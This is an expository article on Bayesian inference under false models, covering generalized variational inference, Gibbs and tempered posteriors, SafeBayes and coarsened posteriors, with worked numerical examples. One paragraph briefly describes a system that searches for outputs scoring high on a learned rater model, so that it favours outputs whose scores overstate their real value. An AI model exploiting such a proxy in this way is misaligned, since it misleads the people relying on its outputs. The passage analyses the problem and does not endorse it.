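# Generalized variational inference and robustness to false models in neural networks and other learned systems

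## What goes wrong when Bayes' rule is applied to a model that is false?

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data in which probability distributions describe whatever is unknown. The analyst writes down a model with adjustable quantities, its parameters θ, and begins with a prior p(θ), the distribution over parameters before the data. The model also has a likelihood p(y | θ), the probability it gives the data y under each parameter. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The outcome is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data:

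p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ

The analyst predicts a new observation ỹ by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive, p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability, but using it for inference takes further assumptions. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022) list three in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*: the prior expresses the best judgement available before seeing the data, some value of θ makes the likelihood identical to the process that generated the data, and computing power is unlimited. For cases where these assumptions fail, they proposed generalized variational inference, which treats the posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem and lets the analyst change the parts of that problem.

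### What counts as a false model

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some parameter value reproduces the process that generated the data, and misspecified if none does. For example, a normal model with variance fixed at 1 is misspecified for data with variance 4, whatever its mean. The statisticians Bernardo and Smith coined the term "M-open" for cases where an analyst applies Bayes' rule to a model while knowing that it is false. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) also describes an "M-complete" class for problems such as protein synthesis, where one may be convinced that a true model exists but be unable to write it down. The paper acknowledges that two people may reasonably disagree about which class a data set belongs to. That disagreement doesn't matter here, because the likelihood in use is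 false in both classes.

Applied statisticians ordinarily work with false models. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, remark that in social science a fairly moderate amount of data would let any analyst reject any model now in use. They sensibly fit such models anyway, since a model's falsehood matters only to the extent that it does harm.

### More data, same error

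Suppose observations come independently from a distribution g that the model cannot match at any parameter value. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from g to a model density p is the average of log(g(y)/p(y)) over y drawn from g. It is zero when g and p are the same and positive otherwise.

Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is the log prior plus a sum of n log likelihoods. Divide by n, and the prior's share shrinks towards zero, while the rest approaches the average of log p(y | θ) under g. That average equals a constant minus the KL divergence from g to the model at θ. Write d(θ) for this divergence and d⋆ for its smallest value. The posterior then behaves, as Gelman and Shalizi put it, roughly like

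p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ p(θ) exp{−n [d(θ) − d⋆]}

If a parameter's KL divergence exceeds the minimum by only 0.01, its posterior weight relative to the best parameter falls by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations and is effectively zero after 10,000. The posterior therefore concentrates at the KL-closest parameter, θ⋆. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that this happens even in models with infinitely many parameters, provided that the prior puts enough mass near θ⋆ and the model is not too complex for the number of observations.

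Several points in the model may be tied for closest to the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior then need not converge. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the posterior odds on 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk. The posterior never stops swinging between near certainty of 3/4 and near certainty of 1/4, however many times the coin is tossed.

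So more data reduce the error that comes from having a finite sample, but they don't reduce the gap d⋆ between the model and the world. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on θ⋆, whether or not θ⋆ is the value we want to know.

Gelman and Shalizi put the harm from using a false model at anywhere from "non-existent to profound". Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that Bayesian regression that assumes normally distributed errors still recovers the right regression function when the real errors are not normal. In other cases, θ⋆ may give misleading values for the parameters of scientific interest, and may not give the best predictions either.

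### The wrong width

Even when the posterior under a false model concentrates around the right parameter value, its spread is usually wrong. If the model is correctly specified, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior is approximately normal in large samples, with the same covariance as the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value under which the data are most probable). A 95 per cent posterior interval then contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples.

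*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the corresponding result for a false model. The posterior is still approximately normal and centres on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ⋆. But the estimate varies from sample to sample with covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n, where D is the variance of the log likelihood's slope across observations. This is called the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, D equals V and both covariances are V⁻¹/n.

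Their example is a normal model with variance 1, fitted to data whose true variance is σ². The 95 per cent posterior interval has half-width 1.96/√n, but the correct half-width is 1.96σ/√n. The ratio of the two does not depend on n, so a larger sample does not reduce the mismatch. The posterior interval's coverage approaches zero as σ grows and 100 per cent as σ shrinks.

In less extreme cases the loss is moderate. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each and fitted a regression that assumed constant noise, when the true noise variance grew with the square of two regressors. The posterior got the slopes right on average, but its nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true slopes only about 87 per cent of the time. The sandwich formula predicts this figure, because the sampling variance of each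 slope in their design is 5/3 of the posterior variance, which implies 87 per cent coverage at any sample size. With 20 regressors and 1,000 observations, coverage for the two affected slopes was 91 and 87 per cent.

Approximating the posterior does not avoid the first problem. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution close to it. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this simpler distribution centres on the same KL-closest value.

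### Ninety-five good points and five bad ones

The pull towards θ⋆ can be strong, and Jewson attributes this to the log score, −log p(y | θ). The KL-closest parameter, θ⋆, minimises the average of this score, which goes to infinity as the model's probability for an observation goes to zero. A single observation that is nearly impossible under the model can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

Suppose we fit a normal model with unknown mean θ, variance 1 and a flat prior to 100 observations. Of these, 95 have mean exactly 0 and variance 1, and the other five all equal 10. The posterior is normal, with mean 50/100 = 0.5 (the sample average) and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean of the 95 good observations is therefore five posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean, and the posterior probability that θ is 0 or less is about three in ten million.

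The log score here is (y − θ)²/2 plus a constant. At θ = 0 each bad point adds 50 to the total, as much as a hundred typical good ones. Moving θ to 0.5 lowers the score by 4.9 at each of the five bad points and raises it by only 0.125 at each of the 95 good ones. The total falls by 12.5, which makes θ = 0.5 about 270,000 times as probable as θ = 0. If the bad points were at 1,000, the posterior mean would be 50, with the same standard deviation of 0.1. Bayes' rule behaves this way because, as Knoblauch and colleagues explain, the observations that fit the likelihood worst are the most informative if the likelihood is right.

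The example is a case of the ε-contamination model, in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the assumed model at some parameter θ₀ and a share ε from an arbitrary source q:

g = (1 − ε) p(· | θ₀) + ε q

Here ε is 0.05, θ₀ is 0, and q puts all its mass at 10. The mean that minimizes the KL divergence is the mixture's mean, 0.5. The table shows what happens as more data are drawn from the mixture, if the sample average stays at 0.5.

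| Observations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Sandwich standard deviation | Distance from 0, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 50 |

The mixture's variance is 5.7, so the posterior is too narrow by a factor of about 2.4 in every row. Correcting the width does little for someone who wants to estimate θ₀, because the posterior is centred in the wrong place. At 100 observations the corrected 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.97 and still narrowly excludes zero, and at 10,000 it excludes zero by a wide margin.

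Whether the posterior is in the wrong place depends on its purpose. If the five points are instrument errors, 0 is the right answer, but if they are real members of the population and the question is about the population mean, 0.5 is right and only the width needs fixing. The data don't determine which case applies. Jewson likewise does not blame either the data or the model, because an outlier may equally be a sign that the model lacks a component.

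### Why a neural network's prior and likelihood are both false

A person looking at a plot of those 100 points would see the problem at once. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking for such problems systematically, by simulating data from the posterior predictive and comparing them with the real data. In the example, the posterior predictive density at 10 is on the order of 10⁻²⁰, so the simulated data would clearly differ from the real data and the analyst would change the model. But this check is not part of Bayes' rule, and Knoblauch and colleagues argue that repeatedly checking and redesigning the model is neither practised nor feasible for large machine-learning models.

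A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The usual prior treats the weights as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which no one believes they are. An individual weight has no meaning that an expert could judge, and independent priors are popular because they need little computation. In a small model, the effect of this error would fade as data accumulate. But a network often has many parameters relative to its observations. The prior then still strongly influences the posterior, and this is the situation in which a reliable measure of uncertainty is most useful.

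The likelihood is no better justified. Classifiers commonly use a categorical likelihood, which models each label as an independent draw from the network's predicted probabilities, but image datasets are not produced that way. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) point out that people collect, filter, label and clean these datasets, and that data augmentation adds altered copies of the same images. For instance, if curators keep only images with clear labels, the labels are less noisy than the likelihood implies.

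A flexible neural network can still be a false model, because its flexibility is mostly in the function from input to output. The noise model around that function can be as rigid as the normal distribution in the example. Knoblauch and colleagues add that enlarging the model while the data stay fixed gives the prior more weight, and so moves the problem from the likelihood to the prior.

Experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Bayesian networks often predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the posterior, which should not happen if the prior, likelihood and computation are all correct. Cheng and colleagues compared four families of priors on three image data sets and found that this "cold posterior effect" depended far more on the approximation method than on the family of priors. Some apparent effects of a false model may therefore come from poor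 approximation. None of the four families was elaborate, so a much better prior might still help.

### Four departures to keep apart

"The model is false" covers several situations, and a method that helps in one may be useless in another.

A wrong noise model is the mildest form of misspecification. All the data come from the process of interest, but the likelihood describes their scatter incorrectly, as in the regression with uneven noise. The KL-closest parameter may still be the one the analyst wants, in which case the error is mainly in the width of the intervals.

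When a share ε of the training data is contaminated, the target is θ₀ rather than the KL-closest parameter. A method succeeds if its answer stays near θ₀ however extreme the source q is. The formula above assumes that q contributes at random, but an adversary who inspects the good data before choosing the bad data can do more damage.

Even a network trained on flawless data can fail on test inputs that someone chooses after training. The theorems on θ⋆ concern averages under the distribution that produced the data. Someone choosing inputs can look for regions where that distribution put almost no weight, so the network's errors there added almost nothing to the average. Limiting the influence of bad training points does not obviously protect against such inputs.

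A flawed training objective can do harm even when every probability statement is correct. Suppose one system learns to predict the scores that human raters give, and a second searches for outputs with high predicted scores. The posterior may describe the scores perfectly. But if the scores differ from what the raters' employer values, the search will favour outputs whose scores overstate their value to the employer, and more ratings of the same kind will only make the system predict the wrong target more precisely.

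## How does generalized variational inference change Bayes' rule?

The optimisation problem that generalized variational inference (GVI) modifies comes from a second way of writing Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Let q be any probability distribution over the parameters, and give it the score

F(q) = E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ))

where E_q is the average over θ drawn from q. The expected negative log likelihood is low when q favours parameters that fit the data, and the KL divergence is low when q stays close to the prior. The distribution with the lowest score is the Bayesian posterior.

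The proof takes a few lines. Writing out the KL divergence gives

F(q) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(y | θ)]

By Bayes' rule, p(θ) p(y | θ) = Z p(θ | y), where Z = ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ is the normalising constant. Substituting this gives

F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(θ | y)) − log Z

Because Z does not depend on q and the KL divergence is zero only when q is the posterior, the posterior is the unique minimiser. Knoblauch and colleagues trace this result back at least to 1975 papers by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan, and note that Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988.

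The coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal prior probabilities. If one toss comes up heads, leaving the probabilities at one half each gives a score of 0.837. Moving all the probability to 3/4 improves the fit but increases the KL divergence, and the score rises to 0.981. Bayes' rule assigns a probability of 0.75 to the value 3/4, which gives the lowest possible score, 0.693.

This form doesn't require the model to be true, so Jewson treats it as the justification for using Bayes' rule with a misspecified model. On this view, the posterior remains valid for anyone who agrees that F measures how suitable a distribution is, and an analyst who disagrees can change F.

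### Changing the loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, kept the KL divergence and replaced the negative log likelihood with an arbitrary loss ℓ(θ, y). The same proof then gives the generalized posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior:

p_ℓ(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) exp{−Σᵢ ℓ(θ, yᵢ)}

The target of a posterior built from a loss function is the parameter that minimises the average loss under the distribution g that produced the data. With the loss |θ − y|, for example, the target is the population median, so an analyst can learn about the median without modelling the rest of the distribution.

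In one application, Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic markers that might predict survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. A full Bayesian analysis needs a model of the baseline hazard, which describes how risk changes over time for a patient in the reference group, even though the baseline hazard wasn't of interest in this study. They instead used a loss from Cox regression that depends only on the order of events, so they didn't have to model it. Among 800 markers around the strongest signal, they found overwhelming evidence for an effect near one marker and weaker evidence at a couple of others.

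But a loss has no natural scale. Suppose the median height of a population is either 1.70 or 1.75 metres, and the first person measured is 1.75 metres tall. In metres, the two losses differ by 0.05, and the odds on 1.75 rise by a factor of 1.05. In centimetres, they differ by 5, and the odds rise by a factor of 148. A likelihood avoids this problem because it must integrate to one over the possible data. For other losses, Bissiri and colleagues multiply the loss by a learning rate w, which the analyst must choose.

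### Changing all three parts

Knoblauch and colleagues made the other two parts of the problem adjustable as well. Their Rule of Three defines a posterior as

q* = argmin over q in Π of { E_q[Σᵢ ℓ(θ, yᵢ)] + D(q ‖ p(θ)) }

Here D is any divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Π is the set of allowed distributions. GVI is the case where Π is a family that a computer can search, such as all distributions that treat a network's weights as independent normal variables. The computer then searches over a finite list of numbers κ, which in this example are the mean and variance of each weight.

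| Method | Loss | Divergence from the prior | Allowed distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | Negative log likelihood | KL | All |
| Tempered posterior | Negative log likelihood | KL divided by w | All |
| Generalized (Gibbs) posterior | Any | KL | All |
| Standard variational inference | Negative log likelihood | KL | A parameterised family |
| GVI | Any | Any | A parameterised family |

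Knoblauch and colleagues derive the rule from two axioms. The first is that a posterior minimises some increasing function of its expected loss and its divergence from the prior. The second is that this function is the same in every problem and yields ordinary Bayes when D is the KL divergence and Π contains every distribution. Adding the loss and the divergence satisfies both axioms. The axioms give the rule only modest support, since anyone who doubts that a posterior should trade loss against divergence will reject them too.

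The modularity theorem describes what the loss, the divergence and the set of allowed posteriors, Π, each do. Without the divergence, the minimiser puts all its mass on θ̂, the parameter with the smallest total loss. Only the loss determines θ̂, so an analyst who wants to learn about a different parameter has to change the loss. Changing the divergence alters how the posterior represents uncertainty about the same parameter, and how far a bad prior can distort the posterior. The choice of Π depends on the computing power available.

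In the sample with 95 good points and five bad ones, θ̂ under the log score is 0.5. Moving it to 0 requires a robust loss rather than a different divergence.

The theorem is about the target, but the posterior need not be centred there. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the same sample gives a posterior mean of 0.25, and doubling the KL term moves it to 0.17. This improvement comes entirely from a prior that happens to be centred on the right answer, and it fades as data accumulate, so it is not real protection against the bad points. A new loss, in turn, usually changes the width of the posterior as well as its target, because doubling the loss has the same effect on the minimiser as halving the divergence.

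### Two places to put a new divergence

Standard variational inference minimises F over a parameterised family. Because F(q) equals KL(q ‖ p(θ | y)) minus a constant, the minimiser is also the member of the family closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence, so most accounts present it as an approximation. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that it is also the best solution within the family to the problem that Bayes' rule solves over all distributions, so a method that selects a different member of the family can at best match its value of F.

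This optimality theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions and guarantees little about the quality of the approximation. If the exact posterior is a standard normal and the family contains only normals centred at −100 and 100, even the optimal member is useless. Other approximations often predict better than standard variational inference. Knoblauch and colleagues' explanation is that F was the wrong objective for the task in these cases, and the other method implicitly minimised a better one.

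Many rival methods still approximate the exact posterior but replace the KL divergence between q and that posterior with another divergence. Knoblauch and colleagues call this discrepancy variational inference (DVI). GVI instead changes the divergence between q and the prior, which leaves the loss unchanged.

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrated the difference with 100 simulated observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 0.65. The component labels are arbitrary, so (μ₁, μ₂) = (0, 2) and (2, 0) describe the data equally well and the exact posterior has two peaks. They then fitted single-peaked distributions. DVI with a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, placed its peak between the posterior's two peaks, at a value that fits the data worse than the values on either side. By symmetry, that value is close to (1, 1),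 where both components have the same mean, and the resulting predictions missed the two clusters in the data.

Standard variational inference and GVI with a Rényi divergence each concentrated on one of the two real peaks. In both methods, placing probability between the peaks raises the expected loss. Leaving out the other peak does no harm here because both peaks make the same predictions, but in a model whose peaks made different predictions, it would understate the uncertainty. GVI can also give a poor result if its divergence term is weighted heavily enough, because the answer then approaches the prior, which is centred at (0, 0) in this example.

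DVI caused a related problem in neural networks. Knoblauch and colleagues compared the methods on regression networks with one layer of 50 units. They followed earlier DVI work in choosing the noise variance σ² by minimising the same discrepancy. But the exact posterior depends on σ², so the optimiser can reduce the discrepancy by picking a σ² whose posterior is easy to approximate. On the Boston housing data, DVI was less certain than standard variational inference about the weights but made much narrower predictions. In GVI, optimising σ² amounts to choosing the best-fitting loss from a set, and uncertainty in the predictions rose and fell with uncertainty in the weights.

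### Computing a GVI posterior

Knoblauch and colleagues give a general-purpose algorithm, black-box GVI. It needs only a way to evaluate the loss, a way to draw parameters from q(θ | κ), and some derivatives with respect to κ. Starting from an initial κ, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw K of the n observations at random, without replacement.
2. Draw S settings of the parameters from the current q(θ | κ).
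3. For each setting, add up the losses on the K observations, multiply by n/K so that the total stands for the whole data set, and multiply again by the gradient of log q(θ | κ) with respect to κ. Average the results over the S settings.
4. Add the gradient of D(q ‖ p(θ)) with respect to κ.
5. Subtract a small multiple of the total from κ.

Step 3 rests on the identity ∇E_q[ℓ] = E_q[ℓ ∇log q], which turns the gradient of an average into an average that samples can estimate. If q is normal with mean m and variance s², the gradient of log q with respect to m is (θ − m)/s². Parameter draws above m that have high losses therefore push m down, and draws above m with low losses push it down less, so that on balance m moves towards the better draws. The loss itself need not be differentiable. The estimates can be noisy, and the algorithm has an optional step that reduces their variance. (The published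 pseudocode adds the gradient in step 5, which would increase the objective. Minimising it requires the minus sign.)

The divergence in step 4 often has an exact formula, for instance when the prior and q are both normal and D is a KL or Rényi divergence. If there is no exact formula but the divergence is an average under q, the samples from step 2 give an unbiased estimate of it. Because the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of an average, sample estimates of it are biased, so Knoblauch and colleagues used only families that have an exact formula for it.

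Changing the loss or the divergence requires editing only the corresponding line of code. Knoblauch and colleagues adapted existing software for deep Gaussian processes, another layered Bayesian model, with fewer than 100 lines of Python. The algorithm finds a low point of the objective, but not necessarily the lowest. If Π contains every distribution and D is strictly convex in q, the objective has exactly one minimiser, but for a parameterised family it is generally hard to show that a minimiser exists or is unique.

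### The dispute over coherence

Bissiri and colleagues require updates to be coherent, meaning that updating on one observation and then on another gives the same posterior as updating on both together. They prove that, among divergences that average a convex function of the ratio q(θ)/p(θ) over the prior, the KL divergence is the only one that meets this requirement.

Another member of that class is the chi-squared divergence, which sums (q − p)²/p over the parameter values. In a small example, the parameter has two possible values, A and B, with equal prior probabilities. One observation gives A a loss 2 lower than B's, and another gives A a loss 1 lower than B's. The table shows the final probability of A.

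| Order of updating | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Both observations together | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| The stronger observation first | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| The weaker observation first | 95.3% | 85.9% |

With the KL divergence, each update multiplies the current distribution by exp(−loss), so the posterior is the same however the data are ordered or split into batches. With the chi-squared divergence, two analysts with the same data, prior, loss and divergence can reach different posteriors if one of them processes the data in two batches. This is a serious drawback for a system that learns from a stream of data, where the division into batches is often arbitrary.

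In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) give a different argument for the KL divergence. Suppose that a problem splits into two unrelated parts, with independent priors and losses that add. If the posterior must split in the same way, the KL divergence is the only divergence in this class that qualifies. They add that the argument doesn't apply where the parts interact, as in ranking problems, time series and networks of connected units. It also doesn't fully exclude the Rényi divergence, which adds up across independent parts as the KL divergence does but lies outside the class that their proof covers.

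Knoblauch and colleagues accept that GVI is not coherent, but argue that coherence is a reasonable demand only if the prior reflects the analyst's best judgement and computing power is unlimited. For network weights, the prior is only a default, whereas the posterior after a first batch of data reflects at least some data. Coherence requires the analyst to treat the two alike, because each serves as the prior for the next batch. An analyst who distrusts only the original prior has a reason to treat them differently.

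The appeal to computing power is also fair, because coherence already fails in most practical work. If the analyst forces the posterior into a simple family after each batch, the result usually depends on how the data are split into batches, even with the KL divergence. The reply shows why an analyst might tolerate this dependence, but the dependence is still arbitrary. The analyst can avoid it by returning to the original prior and refitting to all the data each time, which requires storing the data and repeating the computation.

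Others would object to using GVI at all and say that an analyst with a false model should repair it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, note that the gap between the truth and the best distribution in a model shrinks only if someone enlarges the model or revises its assumptions. GVI only selects among the distributions that the model already contains. Knoblauch and colleagues agree that repair is the right strategy in traditional science, where searching for a better model often teaches researchers something in itself.

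Repairing a false model by enlarging it also has limits. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, observe that a model guaranteed to be correct would have to cover nearly every possible distribution, and that a prior that anyone believes is harder to state for a larger model. Jewson adds that a more flexible model can lose interpretable structure.

An analyst who checks and repairs a model also gives up strict Bayesian coherence, as the GVI user does. According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), an analyst may read posterior probabilities as betting rates if the model holds, but the possibility of rejecting the model after seeing the data undermines the axioms that justify those rates. Repair is still the better choice for a small model with a visible fault, because it removes the source of the error. The case for GVI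 is stronger in a large network, where the analyst may not know which assumption to repair.

### What a probability over parameters can mean

If no parameter value is true, it is unclear what the posterior probabilities are probabilities of. Bissiri and colleagues quote the statistician Michael Goldstein, who wrote in 1981 that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". Knoblauch and colleagues point out that treating the likelihood as a statement of personal belief does not help much, because a likelihood specifies far more probabilities than anyone has time to think through.

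Bissiri and colleagues interpret the distribution as beliefs about the parameter that minimises the average loss. For example, a population has a median whether or not any model of it is true, so a person can have beliefs about the median before and after seeing data. This interpretation works less well for a neural network, because many different settings of the weights may do equally well. Beliefs about the network's predictions would make more sense.

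*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) offers a more modest reading, in which a researcher may temporarily interpret the posterior as if the model were true, while remembering that this is a thought construct and that many other models also fit the data.

McAlinn and Takanashi argue that most generalized posteriors are not beliefs. They prove that a generalized posterior coincides with an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log likelihood, up to a change of scale and a term that depends only on the data. One way to show that a loss meets this condition is to integrate exp(−ℓ) over all possible observations. If the result is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it gives a proper likelihood. For the absolute loss |θ − y|, the integral is always 2. The posterior for the median is therefore the same as an ordinary posterior under a double-exponential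 model of the data, even if the analyst never considered that model and wouldn't believe it.

Many robust losses level off far from θ. When θ is a location parameter, such as the mean in the contaminated sample, these losses cannot come from a likelihood, because exp(−ℓ) never falls towards zero. For these cases, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the posterior as a set of weights in a decision rule, the prior as a default, and the divergence as a penalty for moving away from that default. Under ordinary expected utility, the best rule would put all its weight on the best parameter, so the spread of the posterior reflects this penalty as well as ignorance.

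Their interpretation also limits how analysts can compare models. Adding a constant to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales the normalising constant Z. If two models use different losses, an analyst can therefore give the ratio of their Z values any positive value, so the ratio is not evidence for either model. The colon cancer analysis avoids this problem because it used the same loss with and without each marker's effect, so any added constant cancels. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data.

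The disagreement with Bissiri and colleagues is partly about words, since a person can have beliefs about a median. But how far one observation should change those beliefs depends on how the person thinks the data arose, and a loss alone doesn't contain that information. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that the posterior keeps a probabilistic meaning only if the analyst calibrates the loss against the prior.

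Bissiri and colleagues faced this problem when they grouped 16 southern US states by their voting in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. They used a squared-error loss and no probability model, and they set w by deciding how strongly a statistically significant grouping should change their beliefs. A significance threshold of 0.99 gave w = 0.0036, and a threshold of 0.999 gave w = 0.0012. They describe the result as quite stable, but if two groupings are equally probable beforehand, odds of 10 to 1 between them under the smaller value become 1,000 to 1 under the larger.

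## Does giving the likelihood more or less weight protect against a false model?

The simplest change to Bayes' rule is to raise the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate. The result is the tempered posterior, also known as the power or fractional posterior:

p_w(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^w

Giving the likelihood a weight of w = 1 is ordinary Bayes, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With w = 0.5, two observations count as one, and with w = 2, each observation counts twice. Most statistical work concerns values below 1. Jewson explains that the usual worry is that a false model makes the posterior too confident, and a smaller w spreads the posterior out.

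### One exponent for good and bad data

For the sample with 95 good points and five bad ones, a standard normal prior on the mean θ gives a normal tempered posterior with mean 50w/(1 + 100w) and variance 1/(1 + 100w). This is a special case of a formula in Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the posterior predictive for one new observation.

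| w | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from 0, in posterior standard deviations | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.481 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 1.225 |

Cutting w from 1 to 0.25 doubles the posterior standard deviation but moves the mean only from 0.495 to 0.481. The mean hardly moves because w multiplies every observation's log likelihood equally, so the five bad points have as much influence relative to the others as before. Leaving the prior aside, θ = 0.5 is about 270,000 times as probable as θ = 0 when w is 1, and still 23 times as probable when w is 0.25. If the bad points were at 1,000, the posterior mean at w = 0.25 would be about 48.

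Only the prior pulls the mean towards zero, and it again happens to be centred on the right answer. At w = 0.01 the mean moves halfway to zero, but the 100 observations together then count only as much as one observation at full weight.

### When ordinary Bayes prefers needlessly complex models

The case for small learning rates is stronger in models with many parameters. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a regression problem where ordinary Bayes does badly even though the model contains the right regression function and is false in only one respect.

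The analyst has 50 candidate regressors and doesn't know how many to use. Model p predicts the outcome from the first p of them and assumes normal noise with constant variance. The prior favours small models and centres every slope on zero. Each observation depends on a simulated fair coin toss. On tails, the regressors come from standard normal distributions, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, every regressor and the outcome are exactly zero, so about half the points have no noise.

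The KL-closest distribution uses four regressors and has the true slopes. The easy points lie exactly on its regression function, so they are the opposite of outliers. But the posterior favoured models with many more regressors, and the squared error of its predictions over the first 100 observations averaged about three times that of the best model. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant while keeping the overall variance the same, ordinary Bayes did very well.

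Bayes eventually recovered from the easy points, but it needed many more observations with 100 candidate regressors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from these simulations that it would never recover with infinitely many candidates. Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

None of this contradicts Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, because its limits on the model's complexity are stricter when the model is false.

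The problem comes from averaging over models. At an easy point every slope multiplies zero, so uncertainty about the slopes widens the prediction only at the other points. A posterior that combines a small noise variance with many uncertain slopes therefore predicts narrowly at the easy points and widely elsewhere, which matches the data. No single linear model can do this, so the average gets a better log score than the best single model, even though the models in it have worse regression functions.

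Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses w by penalising posteriors that score well only through averaging:

1. List candidate values of w. They used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each w and each observation i, compute the tempered posterior from the observations before i.
3. Compute the log score of observation i under each parameter value, and average these scores over that posterior.
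4. Add up the averages over all observations and choose the w with the smallest total.

The method departs from Bayesian practice in step 3, because the usual Bayesian order is to average the probabilities first and then score the result. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two parameter values, which give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged probability is 0.5, with a log score of 0.69, whereas the average of the two separate scores is 1.20. The two results are close only if the parameters in the posterior make similar predictions. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried the usual Bayesian order, they got values of w near 1 and the problem remained.

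SafeBayes found the right number of regressors quickly. It needed about twice as many observations as in the experiment with constant noise, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a simpler version with polynomial regressors and 100 points, it set w to about 0.4.

The improvement comes partly from the prior. In a linear model with a fixed set of regressors, a tempered posterior gives the same slope estimates as ordinary Bayes with a prior variance w times as large, so a small w shrinks the slopes towards zero. The true slopes in these experiments were 0.1 or zero, so shrinkage helped. Grünwald and van Ommen were surprised that, with all 50 regressors included, SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes even when the noise model was correct. They traced this to a prior under which much larger slopes were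 likely. When they drew the true slopes from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as SafeBayes.

They call their own design "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. When the easy points were only close to zero, the same failure appeared on a smaller scale. Cross-validation also chose a good w when it used squared error, but it did terribly with the log score. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes assumes a fixed limit on how many times more probable an observation can be under one parameter value than under another. Normal regression with unrestricted slopes has no such limit.

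### Treating the data as approximately right

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reached a small w by another route. They suppose that ideal data from the model exist, and that the analyst sees a slightly corrupted version. Bayes' rule conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observed data, which is false. They condition instead on the two being close: the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the ideal ones is less than some amount R. Because the analyst rarely knows R, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting distribution over parameters is the coarsened posterior, and it is approximately a tempered posterior with

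w = 1 / (1 + n/α)

When n is much smaller than α, w is close to 1. As n grows, w falls roughly as α/n, and the effective number of observations, nw, never exceeds α. The coarsened posterior therefore never concentrates on a single value. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate because more data corrupted in the same way cannot remove the doubt about the corruption.

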